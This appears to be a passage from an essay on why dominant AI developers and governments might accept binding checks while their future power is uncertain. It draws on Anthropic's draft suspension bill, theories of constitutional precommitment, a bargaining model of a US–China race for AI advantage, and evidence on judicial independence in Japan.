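# Why dominant AI developers and governments might bind themselves while their future power is uncertain

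## What it means for a powerful actor to bind itself

Self-binding, also called precommitment, means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. A drinker does it by handing the car keys to a friend before the first glass, and a government does it by accepting a court that can strike down its laws. Political theorists, lawyers and economists have long asked why anyone who holds power would accept such a limit. One answer is that those who hold power today may lose it and need protection from whoever holds it next, and they can best set up that protection while they are still strong. The same question now arises for the few companies and governments that control the most capable AI systems.

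In June 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, asked for a law that would let the government keep models like his company's off the market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. He added the condition that the power stay within those four dangers and that the law guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

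In October Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. Congress had passed no federal AI law when the draft appeared. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was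 still unclear what the incoming Democratic majorities in both houses would do about AI.

So a company at the front of its field has asked for a judge who could stop it. Anthropic is a *dominant AI actor*: a developer or government with more power over the most capable AI systems than those its decisions affect. Dominance in this sense is relative. Anthropic has it over its customers and the public, and the US government has it over Anthropic. Export-control restrictions led the company to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access only on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

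A *check* is a rule or body that can stop, delay or penalise what a powerful actor does, such as the judge proposed in the draft bill. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both promised to admit outside experts as "embedded evaluators", but these experts are not a check because they can only watch and report.

That promise is also not a *binding commitment*, which is a promise that its maker cannot revoke at will, or can revoke only by accepting a substantial loss. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, noted that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. Reuters reported, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (carried by The Indian Express), that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied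 that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. A statute would leave much less room for such bargaining, because a company cannot repeal it.

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep even when doing so requires a sacrifice. Binding and credible usually go together, but a promise can be one without the other. A firm that has long kept its promises, even when it had to make sacrifices, may be believed although nothing binds it. Another firm may sign a strict contract but gain no trust because outsiders can't read it.

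### Ulysses at the mast

The standard model of self-binding comes from Homer. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and live. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed. The plan works because he gives the order before the singing starts and the men who control the rope cannot hear the song.

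Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, turned the episode into a general account in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defined binding oneself as carrying out a decision at one time in order to make it more likely that one will carry out another decision later. He also required the earlier act to set off some process in the outside world, so a smoker has to do something like throw the pack away, not merely resolve to quit. The act must be deliberate, which rules out a smoker who forgets the pack at home. It must also be easier than resisting the temptation later would have been, or a person of weak will would never take the first step.

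In Elster's account, people can bind themselves either by making an act impossible or by attaching a penalty to it. A smoker who takes a long walk in the mountains puts cigarettes out of reach, while one who tells friends that he has quit can still smoke but will face sarcastic remarks. Elster counted penalties like this among the most useful devices in everyday life. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his later book on the subject, gives a fuller list of reasons and methods. People guard against passion, changes in what they want and inconsistency over time by removing options, penalizing them, delaying access to them or staying ignorant that they exist. Few acts are ever impossible in politics and business, so a commitment there nearly always binds because breaking it would do the actor serious harm.

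Spinoza applied the idea of self-binding to the state in the seventeenth century, in a passage that *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000) quotes at length. He wrote that kings usually instruct their judges to do justice without regard to persons, including the king himself if he commands something against established law. A judge who refuses the unlawful command is following the king's earlier, calmer order, as the crew followed Ulysses's. In 1979 Elster suggested in passing that periodic elections might similarly be a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness.

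### Who is tied, and who holds the rope

Elster later changed his mind about the political half of this. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster thought Seip had overstated the point, but found it closer to the truth than the idea that a people writes a constitution mainly to restrain itself. He noted that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

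One of his two grounds is that a constitution binds people other than those who write it, including next year's majority, a rival party and citizens not yet born. An individual has a part that plans ahead and can claim to act for the whole person against a passing urge, but a society has only groups with different views and interests, none of which has an inherent claim to represent the general interest. When one group writes its view into a constitution, the supposed self-binding may just be some people binding others.

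His other reason is that nobody outside a polity can hold it to its commitments. Elster allowed a partial exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can leave a country worse off for breaking a promise but cannot prevent it from doing so. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) traces the worry to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Amendment clauses add to the problem, because a constitution restrains no one if anyone can easily change it, but may one day force the country into disaster if nobody can.

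Anthropic's draft bill fits Seip's point about binding others. It would apply to other frontier developers as well as Anthropic, override certain state laws, and forbid officials from suspending a model except through the Commerce Department's route to the judge. But a company is better placed than a state to bind itself, because it doesn't control the legal system it lives under. A court can hold it to a rule that it has come to regret. A government that promises to restrain its own use of AI has only its own judges to enforce the promise, and its own officials have to choose to obey them, so it needs some substitute for the outside enforcement that courts provide for a company.

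### Holmes, Waldron and the later majority

If constitutions mostly bind other people, those people may fairly ask what entitles anyone to bind them. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework two centuries old should have such power over people alive today, and why a minority should be able to block its amendment.

Stephen Holmes argues that a constitution helps create a people's ability to govern itself, rather than only limiting an ability that already exists. A mass of individuals cannot decide anything until it has settled rules for who votes, on what, and how the votes count. If those rules are open to revision at every vote, the losers can contest each result by reopening them. Founders who make the rules hard to change therefore give their successors an ability to act together that they would otherwise lack. Holmes compared such rules to grammar,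 which restricts how people combine words and thereby lets them understand one another. The argument also extends to some rights, because a people whose members cannot safely speak or vote has no way to find out what it wants.

In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and later work, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison with Ulysses, which he thought missed the point of the story. He argued that choosing a procedure is not precommitment, because a procedure does not rule out any particular decision, whereas Ulysses ruled one out. Constitutions do resemble Ulysses when they put certain laws beyond the reach of a majority, for instance by listing rights that judges then enforce, and Waldron wanted to challenge this practice.

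Waldron's main objection to the comparison with Ulysses is that a later majority can disagree with the founders without having lost its reason. Ulysses does lose his reason at the mast, and he would say so both before and after the song. But suppose a majority writes its view of free speech into a constitution, and a later majority reaches a different view after honest argument. People in free societies disagree on hard questions like this, and nothing shows that the earlier opinion is the people's true voice and the later one a loss of reason, so the founders have only overruled their future opponents. Waldron added that if the real danger were fits of public panic, a rule that delays legislation would deal with them and leave the majority's power intact.

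Another objection is that judges have more discretion than Ulysses' crew, who carried out an exact order. Judges have to decide what phrases like "equal protection" or "cruel punishment" require, so whoever sets up a court gives it the power to interpret limits as well as enforce them.

Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, grants Waldron both of these differences but denies that they settle the matter. He points out that elected representatives are also a small group who use their own judgement and whose majority may disagree with most citizens. Waldron's objections would therefore make a parliament incompatible with self-government too, which Waldron does not believe. Kis then argues that even people who expect to stay perfectly sane have a reason to bind themselves if one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. Those who see this can commit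 to the better procedure and give up the decisions that only the worse one would have allowed.

This reply makes self-binding defensible in principle, but it largely shifts the dispute to whether a court decides better than a legislature, and the later majority may honestly disagree about that too. A popular vote at the founding does not settle the question either because, as Waldron also argued, a people can adopt undemocratic policies by democratic means. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defends precommitment theories against that criticism by asking what further conditions a constitutional right must meet to count as democratic.

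Much of each position still holds. Holmes is right that nobody could decide anything without certain rules, and that even people with no weakness of will have reason to keep those rules stable. Waldron is right that rules settling a disputed question in advance need a defence that addresses the people who will later disagree, and that an appeal to Ulysses does not provide one. Elster's 1979 definition still fits a single actor when someone outside it can enforce the commitment.

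Anthropic's draft contains both sorts of rule. Registered evaluators would examine the models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and a judge would rule on any suspension. That is a way of deciding, so Holmes's argument covers it. The figures of $1 billion and 50 people are a contestable answer to how much danger is too much, and a later Congress could reasonably find them too high. Waldron's point about the crew also applies, because a judge would have to decide what "imminent" means for a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Amodei's demand for safeguards against arbitrary decisions makes sense as a response to that discretion.

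### Four reasons to accept a check

The literature gives at least four reasons why a powerful actor might want to bind itself, and people who praise or doubt self-binding often fail to distinguish them.

Homer's Odysseus has himself bound because he distrusts his own later judgement. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses this traditional form of the idea, in which a person makes a calm decision now to prevent an impulsive one later. The usual political example, which Levinson gives, is a country that protects civil liberties in peacetime because it expects to panic about security in a war. An AI developer might likewise fear that pressure from investors and an approaching launch date will lead its managers to talk themselves out of safety tests they now consider necessary. It could have this fear even if its lead over competitors were secure.

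Some actors want control over their successors. Levinson notes that officials, parties and interest groups often try to protect their preferred policies against later shifts in power or opinion. Suppose that the founder of an AI company is about to retire and writes a charter that the next chief executive cannot easily change. The charter protects the founder's preferred policy, not the founder, who does not expect to be at anyone's mercy after leaving. There is no sharp line between this motive and *entrenchment*, the use of present power to reduce one's chance of ever losing it. A check drafted to constrain only rivals and successors therefore deserves suspicion as possible entrenchment.

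A third motive is that being trusted brings benefits now. Many exchanges require one side to go first, as when a lender hands over money and waits to be repaid. If the borrower can offer collateral, or a court will enforce the debt, the loan goes ahead on better terms. The same is true of governments, and Levinson cites the argument that limits on the English Crown after 1688 let the state borrow more cheaply. He also repeats an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott of what happens when a government cannot commit. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for levees there. People expect it to pay once the houses are up, so they build, and the government pays. For an AI developer, the reward for credibility might be customers, contracts or more lenient treatment from regulators, and it would come while the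 developer is still strong.

The remaining reason to accept checks, the *insurance argument*, is that they protect power holders who later lose power. A governing party that tolerates independent courts loses some cases, but it can sue in those courts when its opponents govern. A leading developer might accept a judge who can halt its models because the same judge could halt a competitor's models if that competitor overtook it.

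Only the insurance motive depends on *expected future weakness*, an actor's belief that it may later be under the power of others. An actor certain of keeping its position for good would have nothing to insure against, but it could still distrust its own temper, want to steer whoever runs the organisation next, and benefit from being believed. Acceptance of a check, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence that a powerful actor fears decline.

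Anthropic's conduct is hard to read for this reason. Amodei argues from danger to the public, and that argument would hold whatever he thought of his company's prospects. The clause that bars other officials from suspending models looks more like self-protection, since the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and the company had to withdraw its best models in June. But the clause addresses Anthropic's existing vulnerability to the government. Accepting a judge to avoid less predictable officials is closer to a trade for immediate benefit than to insurance against losing power later. The insurance motive would be clearer in a developer that sought strict limits on whoever leads the field because the leader might soon be someone else.

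### Three conditions for the insurance argument

For insurance to give a dominant actor a reason to accept a check, three things have to hold together.

The actor must believe that it may become weak, because a leader wrongly convinced of lasting supremacy will see no reason to accept limits in exchange for protection. How likely weakness must seem depends on the actor's attitude to risk and on how much it stands to lose, so even a small chance can be enough if the loss would be severe.

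The check also has to protect the actor once it has been weakened. Anthropic's draft would not cover many ordinary setbacks. If a rival lawfully took Anthropic's customers, for example, the judge could do nothing, because no biological weapon, cyberattack or runaway model would be involved. Even if a rival's model did pose one of those dangers, Anthropic could not bring the case itself. Only the Commerce Department can go to the judge, so Anthropic's protection would depend on the department's willingness to act.

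Last, the check has to be in force when the actor needs it. James Madison, the chief designer of the US Constitution, feared that written limits on power would prove to be "parchment barriers", and Levinson's article is about why people with money and soldiers obey people who have neither. This problem is awkward for the insurance argument. An insurance company does not lose its funds when one customer's house burns down, but a check on power can lose its force through the same event its makers feared, because whoever has grown strong enough to threaten them may also be strong enough to set the check aside.

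## What a bargain is worth before anyone knows who will be strong

A bargain to share future power can insure rivals against losing it, but only while the potential winners are still unsure that they will win. Once everyone can see who has won, the winner has no reason to share power and the losers have little left to offer in return.

### Choosing the rules before the game

The classic account comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rules a self-interested person would want for a community. In the sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider the harm he expects from decisions others make against his interest, and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because he can veto anything that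 would hurt him. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity, when every voter can hold out for the whole benefit. A rational person picks the rule that minimizes the sum of the two. He may want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away his property, and a much looser rule for ordinary public services.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that people with different interests can agree on such rules because nobody writing a constitution can foresee his own part in the long chain of later decisions. He will sometimes be in the winning coalition and sometimes in the losing one, and he cannot tell which on any given issue, so a rule that favours one faction is no use to him. They compare the situation to players settling the rules of a game before they start. The players may still disagree about how a rule would work, but they can't argue from their own advantage because none of them knows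 whom it will help in a particular round.

Buchanan and Tullock also describe what someone would need to push a partisan rule instead of a general one. He would have to foresee which issues will come up, predict how the general rule would decide some of them, and know of another rule that would serve him better. He would also have to judge that the gain outweighs whatever he might lose under the partisan rule on all the issues he cannot foresee, and then get everyone else to agree. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could often make the predictions. But judging the losses requires near omniscience, and a rule that openly serves one group cannot win universal agreement.

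That last obstacle exists only because Buchanan and Tullock assumed that a constitution needs unanimous consent. AI has no such requirement. A company can release a model, and a government can restrict one, without asking the people it affects. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that members of a dominant group who hold power and think themselves superior "would never rationally choose", on economic grounds, to give weaker groups an equal part in government. They said their analysis had little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which has a clear advantage at the founding. But they warned against making too much of this, because coalitions do not last where people can move between groups. A dominant AI actor's present lead is no obstacle to a bargain as long as the actor believes the ranking can still change.

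### Real uncertainty and imagined ignorance

Writers on this subject often borrow the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, and Econlib's review of *The Calculus of Consent* notes that Buchanan later called Rawls's setting "closely related to" his own. An important difference is that Rawls's setting is purely hypothetical. He asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know who they were, and he used the question only to work out what would be fair. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar device, in which each chooser has an equal chance of ending up in any position in society. He concluded that a rational chooser would want the highest average welfare. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would instead choose to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin.

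People are behind a *veil of uncertainty* when they choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them, which often happens in practice. A leading AI company knows how many chips it has and roughly how its models compare with its rivals', but it doesn't know who will lead in ten years.

This partial knowledge changes what a selfish person will agree to. Harsanyi's chooser is impartial because he gives every position the same weight. A real negotiator weighs each position by how likely he is to end up in it, so if he rates his chance of winning at nine in ten, he gives the loser's position only a tenth of the total weight. He may still sign an agreement, but he will want terms that favour the likely winner.

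### Rules that keep their makers guessing

Constitution writers can also create uncertainty on purpose. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, defined a veil rule as one that suppresses self-interest by leaving decision makers unsure who will gain from a decision. For example, an official who puts her shares in a blind trust knows who she is, but she can't tell whether a ruling will raise or lower the value of her portfolio.

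One way to keep legislators uncertain whether a law will hurt them is to make it both general and forward-looking. If they have to write "anyone who steals", there is some risk that the law will apply to them or their friends. Neither feature is enough alone. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor, imagines a statute that condemns to death anyone named Vermeule who steals in the future. That statute is forward-looking, but the legislators know exactly whom it threatens. A general law against past thefts also fails, because legislators need only check that they and their allies have not already stolen anything.

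Delay is another way. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who expects to lose his seat cannot vote himself a rise for his last months in office, and any rise he votes for may go to the rival who beats him. The Emoluments Clause similarly bars a member of Congress, until his elected term ends, from taking a federal post that Congress created, or whose pay it increased, during that term. He might still get the post afterwards, but by then the president who promised it may have left or changed his mind, and a new Senate may refuse to confirm him.

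Making a rule last a long time is a less reliable way to encourage restraint. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason argued that within a few years the descendants of the rich would be scattered among the lowest classes, so even selfish people had reason to care for the poor. Vermeule reports that such appeals largely failed and that many delegates pursued the short-term interests of their states. Someone who discounts the future heavily will take a sure benefit now despite a remote danger, and added uncertainty makes the danger easier to ignore. People who expect their successors to reinterpret the rule have even less reason for restraint. In Vermeule's example, Republicans impeaching a Democratic president may expect a future Democratic majority to explain away their precedent whatever they do.

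Veil rules also deprive decision makers of information they need. If every law took effect ten years after its passage, legislators would have little idea whom it would help, but the country would be governed by laws written without knowledge of its current problems. This trade-off is harsh for AI. If a licensing law took effect in three years, today's leading developer would be unsure whether the law would restrain or protect it, but legislators would be writing rules for models that nobody had yet seen. General wording sacrifices less information. Anthropic's draft bill, which also covers its competitors, has some of this generality. But general wording creates little uncertainty about whom a rule will affect if only two or three companies fit the description and each knows it will continue to fit.

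### What the race is worth to each side

AI systems may do so much research that decades of technical progress take only a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will hold power after such an explosion. For example, the United States and China could promise each other that whichever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one has won, it no longer has any incentive to share. They make the same point about domestic politics. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who discover that AI could give them the power to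 do so will start to resist restrictions on seizing it.

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, later turned this into a small model in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In the model, either the United States or China will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals and stay ahead indefinitely. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. The United States wins with probability p and China with probability 1 − p.

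Each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds the same value, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and a single unit has a value of 0. The race therefore has an expected value of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China.

To compare the race with a deal, we have to convert these values back into units of resources. An actor's *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that it values as much as a given gamble. For the United States this is 10^(4p), the number whose logarithm is 4p, and for China it is 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds both equal 10^2, or 100 units. Each side would therefore give up the race for any guaranteed amount above 100 units, even though the race would bring it about 5,000 on average. The gamble is so unattractive because each side has an even chance of ending up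 with almost nothing.

A deal that divides 10,000 units has to give each side at least its certainty equivalent. Whatever remains is the surplus, the gain the two can share between them:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

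An even split gives each side 5,000 units, with a value of about 3.7. The United States prefers this to racing if 4p is below 3.7, so its chance of winning must be below about 92.5%. By the same reasoning, China accepts if the American chance is above about 7.5%. Both would therefore accept equal shares if the American chance is between roughly 8% and 92%, a range that includes races with a clear favourite.

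Outside that range the sides can still make a deal, at least until the result is nearly certain, but the terms become very unequal. With a 99% chance of prevailing, the United States would insist on at least 91% of everything, while China would settle for about 0.01%. Moorhouse calls this a partial veil and expects bargains to come closer to maximising everyone's welfare as the odds approach even. Real uncertainty can therefore produce agreements that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi would consider fair.

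### Why the gains shrink with delay

If the two sides delay their talks, they will learn more about who is likely to win. Moorhouse assumes that both have the same information and reason well from it. Today's estimate of p then already includes everything they expect to learn, so it equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

On average, however, news about who will be strong shrinks the surplus. The surplus is largest at even odds, and its curve against p bends downwards everywhere, because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is always negative. A move towards certainty therefore reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose (these numbers are not in the paper) that the American chance is 90% today and that news will shift it to either 99% or 81% with equal probability.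 The surplus is now 6,016 units. After the news it will be either 879 or 8,256, an average of about 4,570.

Moorhouse makes the general point that the weaker side can compensate the stronger one for signing early and still leave both better off than if they had waited. In the same example, suppose the two sides always divide the surplus equally. The United States would get 6,989 units by signing today, but the gamble of waiting is worth about 7,490 to it, so it would prefer to wait. China would get 3,011 today, while waiting is worth only about 1,350 to it. China can therefore offer a deal that gives the United States 8,000 units and keeps 2,000 for itself, which is better for both than waiting.

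His result depends on both sides having the same information. If one side has made a breakthrough in secret, it knows its chances are better than its rival thinks, and it will ask for a share that the rival sees no reason to grant. In his calculation, both sides also know exactly what victory and defeat will bring them, so it leaves out any benefit of learning more about what is at stake.

### Where the gain disappears

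Changing the model's assumptions shows more clearly how reliable it is. The figures below are new calculations from Moorhouse's formulas, not results from his paper.

The value of a bargain depends most on each side's attitude to risk. If both sides care about resources in direct proportion to their amount, each values the race at its average payoff, which is 9,999p + 1 units for the United States and 9,999(1 − p) + 1 for China. These add up to 10,001, the total the two will have after the race, so no deal can make both better off. If only one side thinks this way and the other is more cautious, a bargain is still possible. At even odds, the bold side would need just over 5,000 units to give up the race and the cautious side would need 100, leaving about 4,900 to divide. The bold side then acts as the insurer and receives more than half of the total in return.

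Stronger caution makes an even split more attractive. Economists measure caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for the direct proportion above and 1 for the logarithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score above 1 and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, an even chance of winning the race is worth only about 5 units, and a contender would accept an even split until it was about 99% sure of winning. But the federal figure describes ordinary people deciding about their own money. A head of government or a company founder who rose by gambling successfully may be much less cautious.

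How much the loser keeps also matters. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the race would be worth 1,000 units to each side at even odds, and a contender would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 85%. Countries that expect a tolerable life after losing need insurance less. If each side cares only about its position relative to the other, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no bargain can benefit both.

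So far both sides have agreed on the odds, but rivals often don't. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at the same figure above 50%. They can still reach a bargain even if they are surprisingly overconfident. If both think they have an 80% chance, each will accept as little as about 1,585 units, which leaves nearly 7,000 to divide. Above about 92.5%, though, each wants more than 5,000 units, and no fixed split satisfies both. At 95% each would demand about 6,310, for a total of 12,620 when only 10,000 are available. The parties might well be in this position without knowing it, since each would just think the other was being unreasonable.

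A shared danger can make a deal possible again. Suppose each side is still 95% confident of beating its rival, but there is also a 10% chance that the race leaves both with 1 unit, perhaps because someone loses control of an AI system. Each side then puts its chance of ending up with the 10,000 units at 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, which makes the race worth about 2,630 units to it. Together the two sides would demand 5,260 units, less than the 10,000 available, so they could reach a deal. Even a 2.7% chance of shared ruin is enough to make an even split acceptable at 95% confidence, and a side certain of beating its rival would accept one if the chance of ruin were 7.5%.

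This works only if the bargain removes the danger. If both sides signed and then built the same systems just as hastily, the risk would reduce the value of the deal as well as the race, and their disagreement over the odds would again prevent a split. The two sides don't have to be equally afraid. If only one believes in the 10% risk, their demands add up to about 8,940 units, which still leaves room for a deal. But in this model, fear of the technology weakens a side's bargaining position, so the unworried side gets at least 63% of the total.

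The value of a bargain also depends on what the parties agree to do. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued in response to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, that countries willing to cooperate should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. In the model, each side holds 10 units before the race. At even odds the race is worth 100, so a permanent freeze at 10 would appeal to them only if the chance of shared ruin were at least 50%. A temporary freeze is easier to accept because the 10,000 units could still be obtained later. The large gains in Moorhouse's table come from sharing what AI may produce, so parties that give up that output altogether cannot count on them.

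### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The most serious objection to early bargains, and Moorhouse's main worry, is that the parties do not know enough to make them. He distinguishes this from ordinary regret. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money, but the purchase was still sensible. It is worse to realise later that one reasoned poorly even given what one knew at the time. Many societies bar children from signing long-term employment contracts, marrying or getting tattoos because children may not grasp what they are giving up. Adults, and perhaps governments, could be in the same position when they sign away shares of resources that nobody yet knows how to use.

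In the 1990s, the Russian government handed out vouchers that each represented a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and had no experience of stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with enormous holdings. A similar mistake after an intelligence explosion might be permanent if people could no longer earn wealth back through their own work.

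The objection is awkward because, by waiting, the parties would learn more about both what winning means and who is likely to win. They are in danger until they understand what winning means, but they benefit from not knowing who will win. Ideally they would learn only about the stakes, but the same events are likely to reveal both, as when a new model shows what AI can do and who was able to build it.

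One proposal is to make the agreement temporary. A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again towards the end. Moorhouse points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. He suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. But he also notes that whoever is stronger when a fixed term ends will dictate the new terms, and that both sides may start racing beforehand to get ahead.

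In the model, an expiry date could destroy the insurance completely. If two powers share equally for 20 years and one then has a 99% chance of winning a renewed race, the other will have to accept almost any offer above 1 unit. The agreement would have protected the weaker side only while it was safe. A review does much less damage if the old terms stay in force until both sides accept new ones. This lets them correct a shared mistake without giving the stronger side an automatic exit, though the weaker side can block a correction that everyone else thinks necessary.

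Another answer is to let someone cancel a deal that was foolish from the start. Courts already release people from contracts for duress, certain mistakes and grossly unfair terms, though ordinary bad judgement isn't enough. Moorhouse would consider much wider grounds for cancelling agreements about the far future. The parties might name a future AI model and let it decide whether they had understood what they were signing.

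Wider grounds for voiding the deal make the promise weaker, since a winner will easily persuade itself that its earlier offer to share was a misjudgement. This fits Vermeule's doubts about lasting rules, because parties who expect a loose reading later have little reason to make concessions now. The winner may also control the AI model meant to rule on the contract. A voiding clause would be safer if the parties could use it only early on, while the odds were still close to those at signing. A request to cancel would then be more likely to reflect a real mistake, because neither side would yet know which of them would lose by the deal.

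Moorhouse also mentions testing whether people understand such deals before they make them, but nobody has the authority to test a great power. Caps on commitments are more promising. He suggests that no individual should be able to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, which limits the damage from a bad decision.

Even with a cap, the bargain is worth having in his model of two powers (again, the arithmetic is not his). Suppose the race goes ahead and the winner has promised to hand over 10% of its 10,000 units. The winner keeps 9,000 and the loser has 1,001. At even odds, this prospect is worth about 3,000 units to each side, compared with 100 for the race without a promise and 5,000 for an even split. Even a promise of 1% raises the value to about 1,000. The first units matter most to someone who would otherwise have almost nothing, so a small share provides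 much of the protection.

Contenders can also be more confident of winning and still agree to a small promise. A contender would accept the 10% terms until it was about 98.5% sure of winning, so two rivals who each put their chances at 95% could both sign, although no fixed split would satisfy them. Each would expect to be the one giving up the 10% and would consider it a small loss. The winner would have less to gain by cheating, since breaking the promise would increase its resources by only a ninth, whereas breaking an even split would double them.

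But this kind of deal doesn't stop the race, which endangers both sides. The winner also owes the loser the 1,000 units only after it has won, so the loser gets them only if something still makes the winner hand them over.

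## What courts and legislatures show about rulers who expect to lose power

At every election, political parties face a smaller version of the uncertainty over who will gain from superintelligence. The winner controls the police, the budget and legislation for a few years, and the loser has to live with the results. If the insurance argument is right, parties that expect to alternate in power should tolerate independent judges more readily than parties that expect to stay in office. Researchers have been looking for that pattern since the 1990s.

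### Turning the argument into a prediction

Suppose a ruling party has a chance p of keeping power. An independent court costs it an amount c in blocked policies while it governs, and saves it an amount b in opposition. Let r be the chance that the court still works once the party is out of office. In this simplified version of the argument, the party gains from having the court if

(1 − p) × r × b > p × c

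A party might value an independent court's protection in opposition three times as much as it minds the court's limits in government. If the court is sure to survive, the party should want it whenever the party's chance of winning is below 75%. That threshold falls to 60% if the court has an even chance of surviving, and to about 23% if the chance is one in ten. A party that expects to lose may therefore still have no reason to want an independent court if the court is unlikely to survive.

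The prediction is hard to test because nobody can observe what politicians believe about p or r. Researchers use substitutes, such as the gap in seats between the two largest parties, but a party with a narrow majority may still feel safe. Close elections may be a result of independent courts as well as a reason for them, because judges who stop a government from rigging elections keep the opposition competitive.

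According to *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2024), some versions of the theory hold that rulers want courts to protect them from attack after they lose power, while others hold that rulers want courts to keep their laws in place after they leave office. A strong court can do both, but preserving laws is closer to controlling successors than to insurance.

### Japan's long-ruling party

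J. Mark Ramseyer, a Harvard law professor, made an early comparative version of this argument in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994). He argued that politicians leave courts independent when they expect elections to continue (high r) and also expect that they may lose them (p is not high). The United States met both conditions, but Japan met only the first because the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) held power continuously from 1955 to 1993.

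An American federal trial judge has a job for life, usually in one city and at the same salary as every other federal trial judge, so politicians have few ways to reward or punish the judge. Japanese judges join the courts in their late twenties and move to a new post about every three years. A central office of senior judges, the Secretariat, decides who works in Tokyo and who works in a provincial branch office, and how fast each judge's pay rises. The Secretariat answers to the Supreme Court, whose members the cabinet appoints. The LDP could therefore influence a district judge's career without contacting the judge.

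*Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2001) tested whether judges' rulings affected their careers by following about 400 judges who had decided politically sensitive cases. Some had held that Japan's armed forces or the American bases were unconstitutional, some had rejected electoral districts that favoured the ruling LDP, and some had often issued injunctions against the national government. The study used indirect measures of seniority, ability, effort and ideology to compare otherwise similar judges. Judges who sided with the ruling party later got better posts than those who did not, and judges who issued injunctions against the government got worse ones. Among roughly 500 judges hired between 1959 and 1968, those who had joined a left-wing group also appeared to move up the pay scale more slowly.

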